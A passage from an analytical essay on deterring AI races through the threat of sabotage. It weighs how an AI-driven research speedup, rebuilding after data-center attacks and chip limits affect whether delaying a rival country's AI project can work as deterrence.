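The same delay changes the gap between two countries much more once AI has sped up research. Suppose an AI system makes research five times faster, and country A gets it on January 1, three months before country B. By April 1, A has done research that would have taken 15 months at the earlier pace. If an attack instead delays A by 4.3 months and B keeps to its schedule, A gets the system around May 10, 1.3 months after B. In that time, B does research that would have taken 6.5 months at the earlier pace.

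The attack turns A's lead of 15 months of research into a 6.5-month lead for B, because each month of delay loses A as much research as it used to do in five months. The attack would matter much less if AI made research only 1.25 times faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says that how much this would speed up AI development is less well understood.

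### Whether delay can deter

The 2025 proposal for deterrence through sabotage depends on states expecting sabotage to harm them more than racing could benefit them. Abecassis's essay for MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them depend on how long sabotage can delay a rival: the threatening state must be able to carry out its threat, and the harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

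Abecassis doubts that sabotage meets either condition. He expects it to delay a project without stopping it, and thinks a state hoping for world dominance, or afraid of being dominated, would accept a delay. A stronger threat would have to include targets that have nothing to do with AI, which would make a wider war more likely. He allows that a cautious government might give up if it was nearly certain to lose a huge investment.

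Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A rival would have to spend resources on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human help, could also push the rival toward safer ones. This is a good argument that the threat of sabotage has some value, but it doesn't show that a state would stop racing to avoid losing a few months. Their case that it would stop depends on the rival's fear of how far the attacks might escalate.

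In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers, move its training to other sites or spread it across many. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. They add that protecting a project against all of this would take enough time and effort to make the project less competitive.

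Their answer is convincing for the most advanced training runs today, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. It weakens for any fixed capability as software improves, because a developer needs fewer chips each year to reach that capability and so has more places to put them.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the US when they wrote. A commenter on their article replied that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capabilities if progress speeds up, and Hendrycks and Khoja make the same argument. If AI made research five times faster, a six-month lead would equal 30 months of research at the earlier pace. The strength of Wildeford and Delaney's objection therefore depends mostly on the speedup, which nobody can yet estimate well.

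A large speedup could also leave a rival too little time to attack. MIRI's essay warns that AI systems doing AI research on their own could advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from the start of such research to superintelligence at months to years, and states could agree on earlier limits if the time proved shorter. Earlier limits would also help because, in the simulation of attacks on computing capacity, severe attacks delayed a country less the closer it was to superintelligence.

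Delaney counts Chinese attacks as successful if they delay the US by at least six months. He puts the probability of success at about 60 percent, assuming China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. He puts the probability that China expects this, attacks and makes the US back down at about 25 percent. He doesn't claim that a six-month delay would be enough to deter anyone.

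Destroying one run is not enough to delay the developer by even six months. After an attack on the last day of the four-month run, the developer would also have to be idle for about four months if software improves 3× a year, and for more than five months at 10×. Two attacks in a row, each followed by two idle months, would delay it by 7.9 months at 3× but by slightly less than six at 10×.

For deterrence to last, states must also be able to repeat their attacks. Barnett and Scher ask whether they could, since each side would learn from past attacks and strengthen its defenses until no methods of attack were left. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

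Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They aim to hold off dangerous development for some years, which is more modest than permanent deterrence but still difficult. If software progress made training 10 times more efficient each year, three years of it would cut a four-month run to about three hours, unless something also limited the developer's chips or research.

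A standoff in which both sides stop advancing also becomes harder to maintain if they keep adding chips. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but only 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 if it resumes after two, although the gap in capabilities hasn't changed. A country that took ten months to discover the breach would therefore find out before the follower caught up if the work resumed at the start of the pause, but not if it resumed a year later.

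For this reason, Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle data centers and chip factories, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required countries to destroy existing ships. MIRI's essay likewise proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals can observe these more easily than a model's abilities, and a country with fewer chips would need longer to reach a dangerous capability in secret. But everyone would also have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.
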